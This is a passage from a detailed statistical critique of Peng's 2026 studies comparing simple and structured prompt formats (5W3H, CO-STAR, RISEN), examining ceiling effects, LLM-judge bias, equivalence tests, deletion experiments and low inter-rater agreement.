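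The ratio is poor evidence that models disagree most under simple prompts, because a single mark can change it greatly when scores are close to the ceiling. Three answers that score 5, 5 and 4.8 differ by one mark on one criterion, yet their ratio is 1, the largest possible. The ratio does, however, remove a reason for thinking that simple prompts produce more agreement.

Comparing the models' scores with the spread of all the answers avoids this problem. The 180 Chinese answers to simple prompts have a standard deviation of 0.174. If their scores were roughly normal, three picked at random from unrelated tasks would have an average spread of about 0.15. Three models answering the same task had an average spread of 0.160. Their scores were close because almost all scores in the condition were close together, and there is no sign that the models tended to do well or badly on the same tasks.

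So Peng is right that A's small spread in Chinese is weak evidence of agreement. But the small spread isn't necessarily a second kind of inflation, since it would have been just as small if every answer had deserved its score.

Peng's evidence is that A's Chinese spread rises from 0.160 on the composite score to 0.655 on goal alignment. He takes this to mean that different models inferred different intents from the same vague prompt, and that the composite score hid this difference. But the headroom below the ceiling rises by almost the same factor, from 0.162 to 0.656. The spread is 0.57 of its largest possible value on the composite and 0.58 on goal alignment, so the extra headroom could account for the whole increase.

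The judge's generous marks for its own model also contribute to the spread. If each model had scored its own average for A on every task, the spread would still be 0.52. Most of the 0.655 could therefore come from DeepSeek's consistently higher scores, which might reflect better answers or a biased judge, rather than from differences in how the models interpreted individual tasks.

The Japanese results resemble the Chinese ones. A has the smallest composite spread, 0.290, but little headroom, and its apparent consistency disappears when the spread is divided by its maximum possible value.

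The English results contradict the claim as Peng states it, since A's spread is large even before any correction. They are a weaker test of the mechanism behind the claim. If one model's travel scores did collapse as described above, those 20 tasks would account for about 0.63 of the 0.778, and the average spread on the 40 business and technical tasks would be only about 0.22. Spreads for each domain would show whether the spread is small outside travel.

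In English, A's spread is smaller on goal alignment than on the composite, the opposite of the pattern Peng relies on in Chinese. A also has the smallest raw spread on goal alignment in English and Japanese. If a large spread in Chinese shows that models guessed different intents, the small spreads in English and Japanese should count as evidence that they guessed similar ones, but neither inference is safe without allowing for headroom.

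### The simple prompt also leads on goal alignment

Peng suggests looking at goal alignment, which he says partly corrects for inflated composites. If so, the simple prompt should lose its lead on that measure. It does in Chinese, where C is 0.261 ahead, but in English C is behind by the same amount (p < 0.001), and in Japanese it is 0.200 behind (p = 0.027). D also trails the simple prompt by statistically significant margins, 0.256 in English and 0.250 in Japanese. These tests treat the answers as independent, as the Chinese ones did, so the p-values are approximate.

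The differences within each domain are stronger evidence against the original finding. A positive difference means the structured or expanded prompt scored higher on goal alignment than the simple one.

| Domain | Language | C minus A | D minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Chinese | +0.683 | +0.150 |
| Business | English | −0.150 | +0.167 |
| Business | Japanese | −0.034 | −0.317 |
| Technical | Chinese | +0.366 | +0.216 |
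| Technical | English | −0.017 | −0.483 |
| Technical | Japanese | −0.534 | −0.517 |
| Travel | Chinese | −0.267 | +0.083 |
| Travel | English | −0.616 | −0.450 |
| Travel | Japanese | −0.033 | +0.084 |

The first study's strongest result came from business tasks, and Peng attributed it to their ambiguity. A translated request for a market analysis should be about as ambiguous as the original. Yet C's gain of 0.683 in Chinese disappears in English and Japanese, where C scores below the simple prompt in all six comparisons, though three of those gaps are tiny.

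Peng could reply that goal alignment flatters the simple prompt too, because the judge has only a guess at the intent to compare its answers with. That is a fair point about the measure. The judge had the same instructions in Chinese, however, and C won there. The reply therefore needs some reason why the unequal reference helped the simple prompt more in English and Japanese. The structured prompts may have suffered in translation, for instance, giving the judge more faults to find. Or they may have produced worse answers in those languages. (A judge may also grade some languages more harshly than others, but a uniform penalty would not reverse two conditions within one language.)

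Goal alignment isn't a reliable measure in any case. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) examines 25 answers chosen because the judge had given them a 5 despite gaps in their content. Human raters gave these answers an average of 3.12.

In the abstract of his third study, Peng writes that earlier work had shown his format improves goal alignment in Chinese and "generalizes to English and Japanese". The results that held in all three languages were narrower, and none showed a structured prompt outscoring a simple one: C and D beat raw JSON on both measures, raw JSON scored below the simple prompt on the composite, and C and D did not differ significantly on goal alignment.

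Peng considers the similarity between C and D the most important finding in practice, because it suggests that a user could write one sentence and let a model do the rest. C and D did not differ significantly, but this does not show that they are equal. In Chinese, D scored 0.111 lower than C, and a rough 95% interval calculated from the published standard deviations runs from 0.25 lower to 0.03 higher. D could therefore be worse than C by almost as much as C was better than A.

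C and D may also have been more alike than their names suggest. The second study describes C's specifications as manually crafted, but in the first study Peng describes the JSON for B as the kind his platform's expansion procedure would produce, and C as a readable version of it. If a model drafted the specifications for both C and D, their similar scores are unsurprising.

A more basic problem is that the judge checks D's answers against a specification that DeepSeek made up from one sentence. If DeepSeek expanded the bicycle-shop owner's request into a detailed prompt for an investors' report, an answer could follow that prompt perfectly and earn a 5 without helping the owner decide what to stock.

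### Temperature, and one model in three roles

Peng has given two incompatible accounts of how he produced the Chinese answers. In the first study, he reported a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed for every condition. In *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* he reports a temperature of 0.7 for A and 0 for the other conditions. Both papers describe the same answers: A's Chinese means are identical in both, and Peng confirms in the third study that the second study includes the first study's records. The papers also name different versions of Kimi, one of which can handle longer texts than the other.

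The setting was probably 0.7, because Peng gives that value in both later papers and discusses it as a limitation. If the first paper is right, the Chinese comparison of A and C is free of this confound. Peng says he released his generation scripts, which might show which setting he used.

A higher temperature generally makes answers more varied, which would tend to widen the spread between models, so it is unlikely to have caused A's small spreads in Chinese and Japanese. It might have contributed to the large spread in English, but it can hardly be the main reason, because the spread in Chinese was 0.160 at the same temperature.

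The extra randomness could have raised or lowered the simple prompt's average scores, so Peng's advice to treat the differences between A and the structured conditions as upper bounds on the effect of structure doesn't follow. If the randomness made the simple prompt's answers worse, A would lead by even more on the composite at a temperature of 0, and the published difference would be too small.

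DeepSeek-V3 also expanded the prompts for D, wrote a third of the answers and graded all of them. Peng acknowledges that it might favour answers to prompts written in its own style. The averages show no clear sign of this, since D scored lower than C on the composite in Chinese and Japanese and higher only in English. But C and D looked equal on goal alignment, which could happen if D's answers were worse and the judge favoured them.

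The overlap could affect condition A as well. DeepSeek has to infer what the user wanted both when it answers a simple prompt and when it grades the answers. Its own answers may therefore match the inference it grades by better than the other models' answers do, even if all three models' inferences are equally reasonable. This can't be the whole explanation for its high marks, because in Chinese it scored itself just as highly under B and C, where the prompt stated what to check.

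## The frontier-model experiment: structured prompts reach the ceiling

In his third study, also from March 2026, Peng tested three better-known models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 60 tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese under six conditions, which gave 3,240 answers. This time most of the structured prompts scored so close to 5 that they left little room for differences between them, and three of the study's main conclusions depend on such differences.

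Conditions A to D use the same kinds of prompt as before: simple, raw JSON, handwritten 5W3H, and 5W3H expanded by a model from one sentence. E and F use two other popular schemes.

E is CO-STAR, in which the writer states the context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. DataStax's *Generate Prompt*, a guide for developers, credits it to GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In an example from GovTech's *Mastering the art of prompt engineering with Empower*, someone at a non-profit needs a mailing about climate change. The prompt specifies the style of a lifestyle publication, a friendly tone, an audience of readers in Singapore and a length of about 350 words.

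F is RISEN, which stands for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing. Peng found no academic publication for it, but a post on the website of the software company ServiceNow credits it to Kyle Balmer. Peng wrote the CO-STAR and RISEN prompts himself, and he acknowledges that people experienced with those schemes might have written better ones.

The design fixes two faults of the earlier experiments. Every condition ran at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3 was again the judge, but it wrote none of the answers, so it could not favour its own. A different model, Qwen-Max, expanded the prompts for D.

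Peng also dropped the composite, citing dual inflation in his earlier work, and reported only goal alignment. He could have dropped only constraint adherence and kept the other four criteria. The simple prompt had led on those four in Chinese and English, and readers can't check from the third study whether it still does.

### Twelve points lost in 540 answers

| Condition | Mean goal alignment | Headroom | Points lost over 540 answers |
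|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple | 4.463 | 0.537 | 290 |
| B, raw JSON | 4.141 | 0.859 | 464 |
| C, 5W3H by hand | 4.683 | 0.317 | 171 |
| D, 5W3H expanded by a model | 4.930 | 0.070 | 38 |
| E, CO-STAR | 4.978 | 0.022 | 12 |
| F, RISEN | 4.983 | 0.017 | 9 |

The last column, calculated from the published means, gives the total number of points by which the answers in each condition fell short of full marks. At least 528 of the 540 CO-STAR answers must have scored 5. In the first study, the simple prompt's composite score was the one near the ceiling, but here the expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts score much closer to it than the simple prompt does.

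The hand-written 5W3H prompt didn't reach the ceiling, and in English it again scored lower than the simple prompt. This was true for each of the three models, and the averages were 4.250 and 4.500. The gap of 0.250 is almost the same as the 0.261 in the second study, although all the answering models had changed. In his summary, Peng contrasts his "structured frameworks", D, E and F, with "unstructured conditions" whose means run from 4.141 to 4.683, but 4.683 is the mean of C, his own format written out by hand.

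It is also unclear what the judge compared the answers with. Peng writes in the method section that the judge received the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of each answer, but in the limitations section he writes that it also judged structured conditions against their "richer explicit specifications". If the method section is right, every condition had the same short reference, and a score of 5 does little to show whether an answer met the extra details in a structured prompt. If the limitations section is right, the references were unequal, as in the first study. Peng acknowledges that part of the structured prompts' advantage may come from the judge having more information, and he thinks the problem is worse here than in his earlier work.

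One result suggests that the judge did see the specifications. GPT-4o's Japanese answers to the expanded prompts averaged only 4.600, and according to Peng the judge noted missing figures and visual elements "that the prompt explicitly requested". The same model's answers to simple prompts, which included no request for figures or visuals, averaged 4.950, though they may well have lacked them too.

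The 8,000-character limit also kept the judge from checking the end of long English answers. That is only about 1,300 words of English, and the tasks typically called for 500 to 3,000.

This judge's near-perfect scores may also be too high. In his fourth study, Peng had two people rate ten answers to complete 5W3H prompts. Their average rating was 3.90, while DeepSeek-V3's was 4.90. Ten answers is a very small sample, but the one-point gap is more than 14 times the distance between D's score and the maximum.

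### A 24-fold fall in spread

In Peng's most striking result, "cross-language" spread falls 24-fold, from 0.470 for the simple prompt to 0.020 for CO-STAR. He concludes that structured prompts make goal alignment "nearly independent" of the language of the request.

Both figures are standard deviations of nine means, one for each combination of three models and three languages, so they mix differences between languages with differences between models. For the simple prompt, about 67% of the variance in the nine means comes from differences between the models' overall averages, mostly because Gemini scored lower than the other two. Differences between the languages' overall averages account for 4%. The other 29% comes from particular combinations, such as Gemini doing much worse in Chinese and Japanese than in English.

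The ceiling limits how large CO-STAR's standard deviation could be. By the limit derived earlier, nine means averaging 4.978 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.022 × √9, or about 0.066. An average that high guaranteed that CO-STAR's spread would be at most a seventh of the simple prompt's, even if its few lost points had all fallen on one model in one language.

Peng also publishes the spread across languages for each model separately, which is the right quantity for his claim:

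| Condition | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini | All nine means | Largest possible for nine means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple | 0.180 | 0.277 | 0.428 | 0.470 | 1.33 |
| C, 5W3H by hand | 0.289 | 0.362 | 0.527 | 0.378 | 0.95 |
| D, 5W3H expanded | 0.010 | 0.203 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.21 |
| E, CO-STAR | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| F, RISEN | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

(The last column is calculated from the means. The bottom of the scale also limits A's value.)

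Computing the spread across languages separately for each model doesn't make the reduction smaller. The average spread for the three models falls from 0.295 to about 0.010 with CO-STAR, roughly 30-fold. But these ratios mean little this close to the ceiling. One point on one answer changes a mean of 60 answers by 0.017, so a spread of 0.020 represents a few lost points. Claude's spread with CO-STAR is 0 because all 180 of its answers scored 5, which makes its reduction ratio infinite.

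The hand-written 5W3H prompt is a better test, because it is structured but still has some headroom. Each model's scores vary more across languages with it than with the simple prompt, by 0.109 for Claude, 0.085 for GPT-4o and 0.099 for Gemini. Headings alone therefore don't make scores independent of language. Low English scores cause most of the variation for C, and raw JSON, which carries a similar specification, also scored lowest in English, so the English specifications may have a fault. Peng wrote or generated the prompts for D, E and F in each language, which could have helped those prompts avoid the fault.

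He also cites Levene's test, which checks whether groups of scores are equally spread out. The p-value was 0.075 for the simple prompt and well above that for CO-STAR and RISEN, so none of the results is significant at the usual 5% level. The test compares the spread of scores within each language and cannot show whether the languages' averages agree.

The narrower conclusion still holds. With the expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts, this judge gave almost everything full marks in all three languages, apart from GPT-4o's Japanese answers to D. It often gave lower marks to answers to the simple prompt, especially Gemini's. This difference in scores is real, but it doesn't show how consistent the answers were in ways that a score of 5 can't reflect.

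### Equivalence with no room to differ

The second conclusion is that 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN work equally well. Peng used an equivalence test, which is the right kind for this claim. The test starts by assuming that two conditions differ by at least 0.2 points, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. D scored 0.048 below CO-STAR and 0.054 below RISEN, and CO-STAR scored 0.006 below RISEN. All three pairs passed with p < 0.001.

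The comparisons were almost certain to fall within the 0.2-point margin. Every mean was between 4.9 and the maximum of 5, so no two could differ by as much as 0.1. With 540 matched pairs of answers, the uncertainty in each difference was also only a few hundredths of a point.

The capped normal distribution from the first worked case illustrates what such a test can miss. If hidden scores have a standard deviation of 1, an observed mean of 4.930 corresponds to a hidden mean of about 6.1, and 4.978 to about 6.6. The hidden means differ by half a point, more than twice the margin, yet the observed scores easily pass the test. These hidden means are not estimates for this experiment. Most of D's deficit comes from GPT-4o's Japanese answers, which account for 24 of D's 38 lost points.

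Peng calls the ceiling the study's "primary limitation" and says the result means that all three schemes saturate the measure. He suggests using a scale from 1 to 100 or asking a judge to pick the better of two answers. The later *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) is less careful, and states that structured intent outperformed CO-STAR and RISEN on "fidelity-sensitive dimensions". The third study did not score separate dimensions, and both rival schemes were slightly ahead of D on the one score it reported.

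He also concludes from the similar scores that breaking a request into headings itself improves the answers, whichever headings a scheme uses. His hand-written condition is evidence against this. C and D use the same eight headings, yet C scored 0.247 lower overall and 0.717 lower in English. Something other than the headings must matter, perhaps the details under them or the quality of the writing.

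Peng's six conditions also omit the comparison most important to this conclusion, between a structured prompt and the same details written as an ordinary paragraph. The structured prompts contain far more information than the simple one, so without that comparison he can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the headings.

### The weakest model had the most to gain

Peng calls his third conclusion weak-model compensation. Moving from the simple prompt to the expanded 5W3H prompt raised Gemini's average by 1.006 and Claude's by only 0.217. The gains differed between models (p < 0.001) on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks across several groups. Peng infers that a strong model can work out unstated wishes for itself, while a weaker one needs them stated in the prompt.

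The gains look different as a share of the headroom each model had under the simple prompt:

| Model | Mean, A | Mean, D | Gain | Headroom under A | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.778 | 4.994 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.656 | 4.833 | 0.178 | 0.344 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.956 | 4.961 | 1.006 | 1.044 | 96% |

Claude's answers lost 40 points under the simple prompt and 1 under the expanded one, while Gemini's lost 188 and 7. Claude's score could have risen by at most 0.222, so its gain of 0.217 against Gemini's 1.006 doesn't show that it benefited less. The two models recovered similar shares of their lost points, but this doesn't show that they benefited equally. Both finished almost at the top of the scale, so their gains mainly reflect how far below it they started.

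GPT-4o also breaks the pattern that Peng describes. It started lower than Claude but gained less because of its poor Japanese result. In Chinese and English, it recovered 53 of the 59 points it had lost, or 90%. Of the nine combinations of model and language, seven had a simple-prompt average below 4.9, and in all seven the expanded prompt recovered between 89% and 100% of the lost points. The other two, Claude and GPT-4o in Japanese, started at 4.983 and 4.950 and had almost nothing to gain.

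Peng notes that business tasks improved most from A to D, by 0.667, and attributes this to their greater complexity. But travel tasks gained the most as a share of headroom, at 93%, compared with 88% for business tasks and 81% for technical tasks.

Peng acknowledges that he can't fully rule out a ceiling effect, but he gives two reasons for preferring his own explanation. One is that Gemini's score under D nearly matches Claude's, which he takes as a sign that structure closes a gap in ability. But two scores near the maximum would nearly match whether or not the gap had closed. He also argues, correctly, that a ceiling cannot create Gemini's gain. Either its answers improved or the judge had some reason to grade them more leniently. But the scale limited how much Claude's score could rise, which makes the two models' gains hard to compare.

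His other reason, that the pattern holds in all three languages, is wrong. In English, GPT-4o gained 0.533, Gemini 0.517 and Claude 0.350, which is also the order of their headroom. Gemini's simple-prompt average in English was higher than GPT-4o's, so Gemini can hardly be called the weakest model there. In Japanese, Claude gained nothing and GPT-4o's score fell. Even a consistent pattern would not be evidence against a ceiling effect, because the scale stops at 5 in every language.

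Peng attributes GPT-4o's fall in Japanese to "encoding overhead", meaning that eight headings were too many for the model to follow on complex tasks. The fall came entirely from business and technical tasks, since travel tasks scored 5.000 under both prompts. But the number of headings is a poor explanation, because GPT-4o averaged 4.917 in Japanese with the hand-written prompt, which also has eight. The expanded prompts may have required more, or required things that GPT-4o could not easily supply in text.

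All three models are now out of date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that Claude Sonnet 4 retired on 15 June 2026, less than three months after the study, and that newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default. Nobody can now repeat the Claude part of the experiment on Anthropic's own service, or run its current models at temperature 0. Newer models may gain more or less from structured prompts, but if their answers are better to begin with, this judge's scores will have even less room to rise on the same scale.

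### Fifty users were harder to please

In the same study, 50 people also tried Peng's platform on a task they chose, with the AI model they normally used. Each person first sent a one-sentence request, then the platform's expanded 5W3H prompt, and then the same prompt after editing it. They rated their satisfaction with each result from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.16, 3.66 and 4.04, and all the differences were statistically significant. The average number of rounds of interaction fell from 4.05 without 5W3H to 1.62 with it.

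Everyone tried the prompts in the same order, which Peng calls a fundamental limitation. By the third attempt, users had seen two answers to their own question and had thought more about what they wanted. He accepts that this learning almost certainly explains some of the rise. The participants also knew which prompt they were using, and they came through personal networks and social media, so some may have wanted the platform to do well. Peng claims that contacting people separately removed the pressure to give expected answers, but it can't have, because each of them could see which version had taken more work.

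Some errors ran the other way. A few participants mistook the expanded prompt for the finished answer, which probably lowered their ratings of it.

The users' ratings and the judge's scores are not directly comparable, because people rated satisfaction with their own tasks, and 76% of them used DeepSeek or Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, while 8% used ChatGPT or Gemini. Expanding the prompt raised the judge's average by 0.467 points and the users' by 0.50, but the judge's scores had much less room to rise. The increase closed 87% of the gap to the maximum score for the judge and 27% for the users.

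Editing the expanded prompt then raised satisfaction by another 0.38. Practice may explain some of that gain, but at this step users could also correct details the platform had guessed wrongly, such as the audience. Of the users, 32% said the expansion needed no changes, and 50% adjusted only one or two headings. On the judge's scale, the unedited prompts already averaged 4.930, so corrections could have raised the score by at most 0.07.

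## The deletion experiment: full marks for answers with missing content

In his fourth study, from May 2026, Peng examined what an answer can leave out and still score 5 on goal alignment, the measure he had relied on since his first study. He deleted one part of a detailed prompt at a time and had the judge check how much of the full prompt each answer still matched. This tests whether goal alignment distinguishes complete answers from incomplete ones, but it can't show whether one-sentence requests score too high, because even the shortened prompts kept seven of their eight headings.

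### Seven deletions for each task

The 30 tasks covered travel, business and technical documentation, with ten in each area. Peng wrote each task as a full 5W3H prompt, then made seven shorter versions, each without one heading and its content. He always kept the "what" heading, which names the task, and left the remaining text unchanged. He did not tell the answering models that anything was missing.

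One full prompt is for a five-day guide to New York. Under "how much", it specifies 15 to 20 major attractions, 10 to 15 restaurants, a budget of 1,500 to 3,000 per person and a length of 3,000 to 4,000 words. Peng says his company's platform generated this prompt, so, as in condition D of the earlier studies, a model supplied at least part of "what the user wanted".

The three Chinese models from the first study and the three models from the third gave 1,440 answers in Chinese. Only Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in English and Japanese, giving 720 answers in each language and bringing the total to 2,880. DeepSeek-V3 judged all the answers, so it again graded its own in Chinese.

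### One score for slots, another for content

The judge first scored each answer for goal alignment. In a second pass, it gave a slot mark and a content mark for each heading, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The slot mark records whether the answer contains anything of the right kind, and the content mark records whether what it contains matches the full prompt, including the deleted part. If the New York guide gives a budget of 800 per person, it fills the budget slot but gets the content wrong.

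Each heading also has a weight wᵢ, which depends on the type of task, and the weights add up to 1. If rᵢ is the slot mark for heading i and fᵢ is its content mark, then

slot score = Σ wᵢrᵢ and fidelity score = Σ wᵢfᵢ.

In one of Peng's examples, DeepSeek-V3 answered a business prompt without its method heading. The full prompt had asked for a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) and Porter's Five Forces. The answer used neither. It scored 5 for goal alignment and 0.6 for fidelity. Peng doesn't list the separate marks behind the 0.6, but this invented set would produce it:

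| Heading | Weight | Content mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 |
| How to do (deleted) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Why | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Who | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| How much | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| When | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Where | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| How feel | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.600 |

If the answer had used some other method of analysis and covered every other heading, its slot score would be 1.

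In this set, only half of the lost 0.4 comes from the deleted method, and the rest comes from headings that the model could read. With eight equal weights, an answer that missed the deleted part completely and matched everything else would score 0.875. To fall below 0.8, Peng's threshold for a deficit, an answer must either miss a heading with a weight above 0.2 or also miss something that the prompt stated.

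### Full marks were the usual score

In Chinese, 84.7% of the answers scored 5 for goal alignment. The judge's bias toward its own model can't explain much of this, because even if all 240 of DeepSeek's answers scored 5, about 82% of the other models' answers must have too.

Of all 1,440 Chinese answers, 370 (25.7%) scored 5 for goal alignment but below 0.8 for fidelity. That is 30% of the answers with full marks. The share was 58.6% in English, and Peng gives no figure for Japanese. He calls this pattern the structural-fidelity split, meaning that an answer has the expected sections but the wrong content. However, the count doesn't use the slot score, so it can't show whether those answers had the expected sections.

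The English figure covers only the 634 answers that had both scores after quality checks. The other 86 matter little here, because the share of all 720 would be between about 52% and 64% whatever they scored. The mix of models matters more, because six models answered in Chinese and three in English. Comparing the same three models in both languages would show how much of the difference between languages remains.

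The ceiling problem also occurs with prompts that state many requirements. Every prompt had at least seven headings, yet the judge gave most answers a 5, so a lack of stated requirements in the prompt can't be the only cause of scores clustering at the top. But the judge may not have seen those requirements.

### What the judge saw when it gave a 5

Peng writes that he didn't tell the judge which version of the prompt had produced each answer, and that he gave it information in stages over the scoring passes. He doesn't say what the judge received in the first pass, when it scored goal alignment, and the meaning of the 5 in the SWOT example depends on that.

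If the judge had the full prompt, it overlooked that the answer lacked two methods named in the prompt, and the 5 was a mistake. If it had the shortened prompt, the 5 could be correct, because that prompt didn't require a SWOT analysis. If it had only the task's title, it was guessing at the user's intent, as it did for simple prompts in the first study.

Peng's description fits the title best. Progressive disclosure suggests that he held back the full prompt until content marking required it, and a shortened prompt would have revealed which heading was missing. This is only an inference, but the released scripts may show whether it is correct.

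If this is right, the two scores differ both in what the judge compared the answer with and in how finely it graded. Peng attributes the gap to the second difference, arguing that one overall score loses detail that separate marks preserve. He may be right, but the overall score could also have been much lower if the judge had read the full prompt first. Scoring goal alignment again after showing the judge the full prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

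### Models supplied a method more easily than an audience

Peng also asked which deleted parts models could make up for. He called a part "public" for a given task and model if the fidelity score was at least 0.7 without it, and "private" otherwise. The deleted part counted as public in 795 (31.5%) of the 2,520 answers to shortened prompts.

Method was the easiest part to supply, at 55.0%, and audience the hardest, at 15.6%. This gap is roughly what one would expect, because a model asked for a market report will often use a standard method that the user would have chosen too, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the reader owns a bicycle shop. The rate was 51.4% for travel tasks, 22.7% for business tasks and 20.5% for technical tasks.

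In some of these successes, the model doesn't have to guess the missing content, because another part of the prompt implies it. In the New York prompt, the "where" heading specifies a focus on Manhattan, with trips to Brooklyn and Queens. The "what" heading already names the city, and almost any New York guide would cover those boroughs.

Peng found something similar when he had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 label each of the 210 combinations of task and deleted part by whether the title and domain made the missing content predictable. The two models gave the same label to 55.2% of the combinations. The labels correlated only weakly with the recovery rates (rank correlation 0.157, p = 0.496). For the location in travel tasks, 85% of answers counted as recovered, but the models labelled the content predictable in only 10% of cases. Peng concludes that an ordinary default can match a specification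 even when nobody could have predicted that specification. The labels for audience agree better with his results, since neither model labelled any audience as predictable.

It is unclear which fidelity score had to reach 0.7, but it was probably the deleted part's own mark. The definition seems to refer to the whole answer's score, which the published totals rule out. At least 669 Chinese answers to shortened prompts must have scored 0.8 or more overall, and the English rates imply another 154 public cases, which together exceed the total of 795. If the cut-off did apply to the deleted part's mark, Peng's check that cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8 give stable results could not have found a difference, because that mark can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 and all three cut-offs require a 1.

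### Deleting a part hardly changed fidelity

If the deletions caused the missing content, fidelity should fall when a part disappears. Peng reports that it rose by an average of 0.118 in the public cases and fell by 0.061 in the private ones. The average over all the answers is therefore

(795 × 0.118 − 1,725 × 0.061) / 2,520 ≈ −0.005.

With equal weights, a model's score would drop by 0.125 if it entirely lost a part it had matched perfectly. The average drop was about 4% of that.

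Peng calls the rise in the public cases "super-recovery". But he chose those cases by how well they scored after the deletion, and a group chosen that way will tend to look improved because it favors answers whose scores happened to come out high. He acknowledges that the classification is partly circular. The overall average includes every case, so it doesn't have this problem.

Peng's tests of the two new scores also count against his interpretation. Deleting a heading lowered the slot score in 78% to 89% of the tests, depending on the language, and lowered fidelity in 0% to 22%. Peng takes this as evidence that models rebuild the missing section but rarely give it the right content. But if the tests measure what he says they do, models usually left the section out or covered it less fully, and the match with the full prompt rarely got worse.

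The most likely explanation is that fidelity was already imperfect with whole prompts. In the human check described below, the judge's marks for ten answers to whole prompts averaged 0.852, so the models missed some requirements even when they were given all of them. Hao, Yu and You built a benchmark of 20,068 problems to measure this kind of failure, and they report in *Beyond Facts* that language models given several conditions tend to satisfy only some of them, either leaving conditions out or answering ones they have invented. A low-fidelity answer may therefore mean that the model ignored an instruction it had, whereas Peng's account concerns intentions that never reached the model.

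A separate count of the low-fidelity answers from whole prompts would help to distinguish these explanations, but Peng gives only a combined total. Of the 1,440 Chinese answers, 180 came from whole prompts. If those answers had full marks and low fidelity as often as the rest, they would make up about 46 of the 370 cases, and deletion would not have affected how common the problem was.

The English figure may include almost no answers to whole prompts to compare with the answers to shortened ones. All 630 answers to shortened prompts had valid fidelity scores. If they all had goal alignment scores too, only 4 of the 634 answers in the figure came from whole prompts.

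### Sixty answers read by two people

Two people, both research collaborators, scored 60 of the answers without knowing the judge's scores or which version of the prompt had produced each answer. Rater A knew the 5W3H scheme and Rater B didn't. Peng chose the answers in four groups:

| Group | Answers | Goal alignment, Rater A | Goal alignment, Rater B | Rater average | Judge | Fidelity, raters | Fidelity, judge |
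|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave 5, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 3.12 | 5.00 | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| Judge gave 5, fidelity 0.9 or more | 15 | 3.67 | 4.13 | 3.90 | 5.00 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Whole prompt | 10 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 4.90 | 0.719 | 0.852 |
| Judge gave 3 or less | 10 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.616 | 0.720 |

Peng emphasises the 25 low-fidelity answers, which the raters scored 3.12 on average (95% interval ±0.31) and the judge scored 5 every time. That gap of 1.88 is large, but most of it isn't specific to answers with missing content, because the judge also scored the high-fidelity answers 1.10 above the raters and the whole-prompt answers 1.00 above them. About 0.8 of the gap is therefore associated with low fidelity, and the rest is how far the judge usually scores above the raters when it gives an answer close to full marks.

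The remaining 0.8 is the best evidence in the study. The judge gave a 5 to every answer in the first two groups, yet the raters put the groups 0.78 apart. If both groups' ratings were equally spread out, a rough 95% interval for that difference is 0.3 to 1.3. Both raters saw the difference, and it was larger for Rater B (0.93) than for Rater A (0.63), so familiarity with Peng's scheme probably didn't cause it. The raters also scored the 25 low-fidelity answers almost the same as the ten the judge had given a 3.

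So the fidelity score separated better answers from worse ones among those with full marks. But the raters also marked each heading's content, which required the full specification. If they had the specification in mind when they scored goal alignment, they could have marked an answer down for lacking a SWOT analysis, while a judge with only the title had no reason to. The raters' extra information could then explain some or all of the 0.8. Also, neither rater was a user who had wanted the report or the travel guide.

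The exact boundary between high and low fidelity is not very reliable. The raters' marks for the high-fidelity group averaged only 0.759, below Peng's cut-off of 0.8. The table also gives an average of 0.895 for 15 answers that each scored at least 0.9, which is impossible. Peng may have scored some answers twice or rounded the scores before choosing the answers.

### The raters barely agreed on goal alignment

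The two raters' agreement on goal alignment, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.006. Kappa compares the share of answers on which raters give exactly the same score, pₒ, with the share expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If the raters would have matched on 30% of the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.006 means that they matched on 30.4%.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings fall in one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time on one criterion but had a kappa of −0.11. This probably doesn't explain the low kappa here. The two raters' averages for the groups range from 2.40 to 4.20, and they differed by 1.2 points on the ten answers the judge had scored lowest.

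Ordinary kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends using weighted kappa for 1 to 5 ratings, because it gives partial credit for near misses. Peng doesn't say that he used it. If one rater always scored a point higher than the other, they would rank the answers identically, but their ordinary kappa would be zero or negative.

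For fidelity he reports a rank correlation of 0.478 between the raters and concludes that they agreed much better on it, but a rank correlation isn't comparable to a kappa. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), people and models rating the same texts had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 but kappas of only 0.34 to 0.44. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.478 and 0.006, so the raters may well have agreed better on fidelity, but we would need the same statistic for both scores to know by how much.

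The average of 3.12 still has some value despite the poor agreement, because random differences between raters partly cancel over 25 answers. But the published interval reflects variation between answers and doesn't allow for another pair of raters being stricter or more lenient. With two raters this far apart, that omission could matter a good deal.

### How the choice of answers affects the correlations

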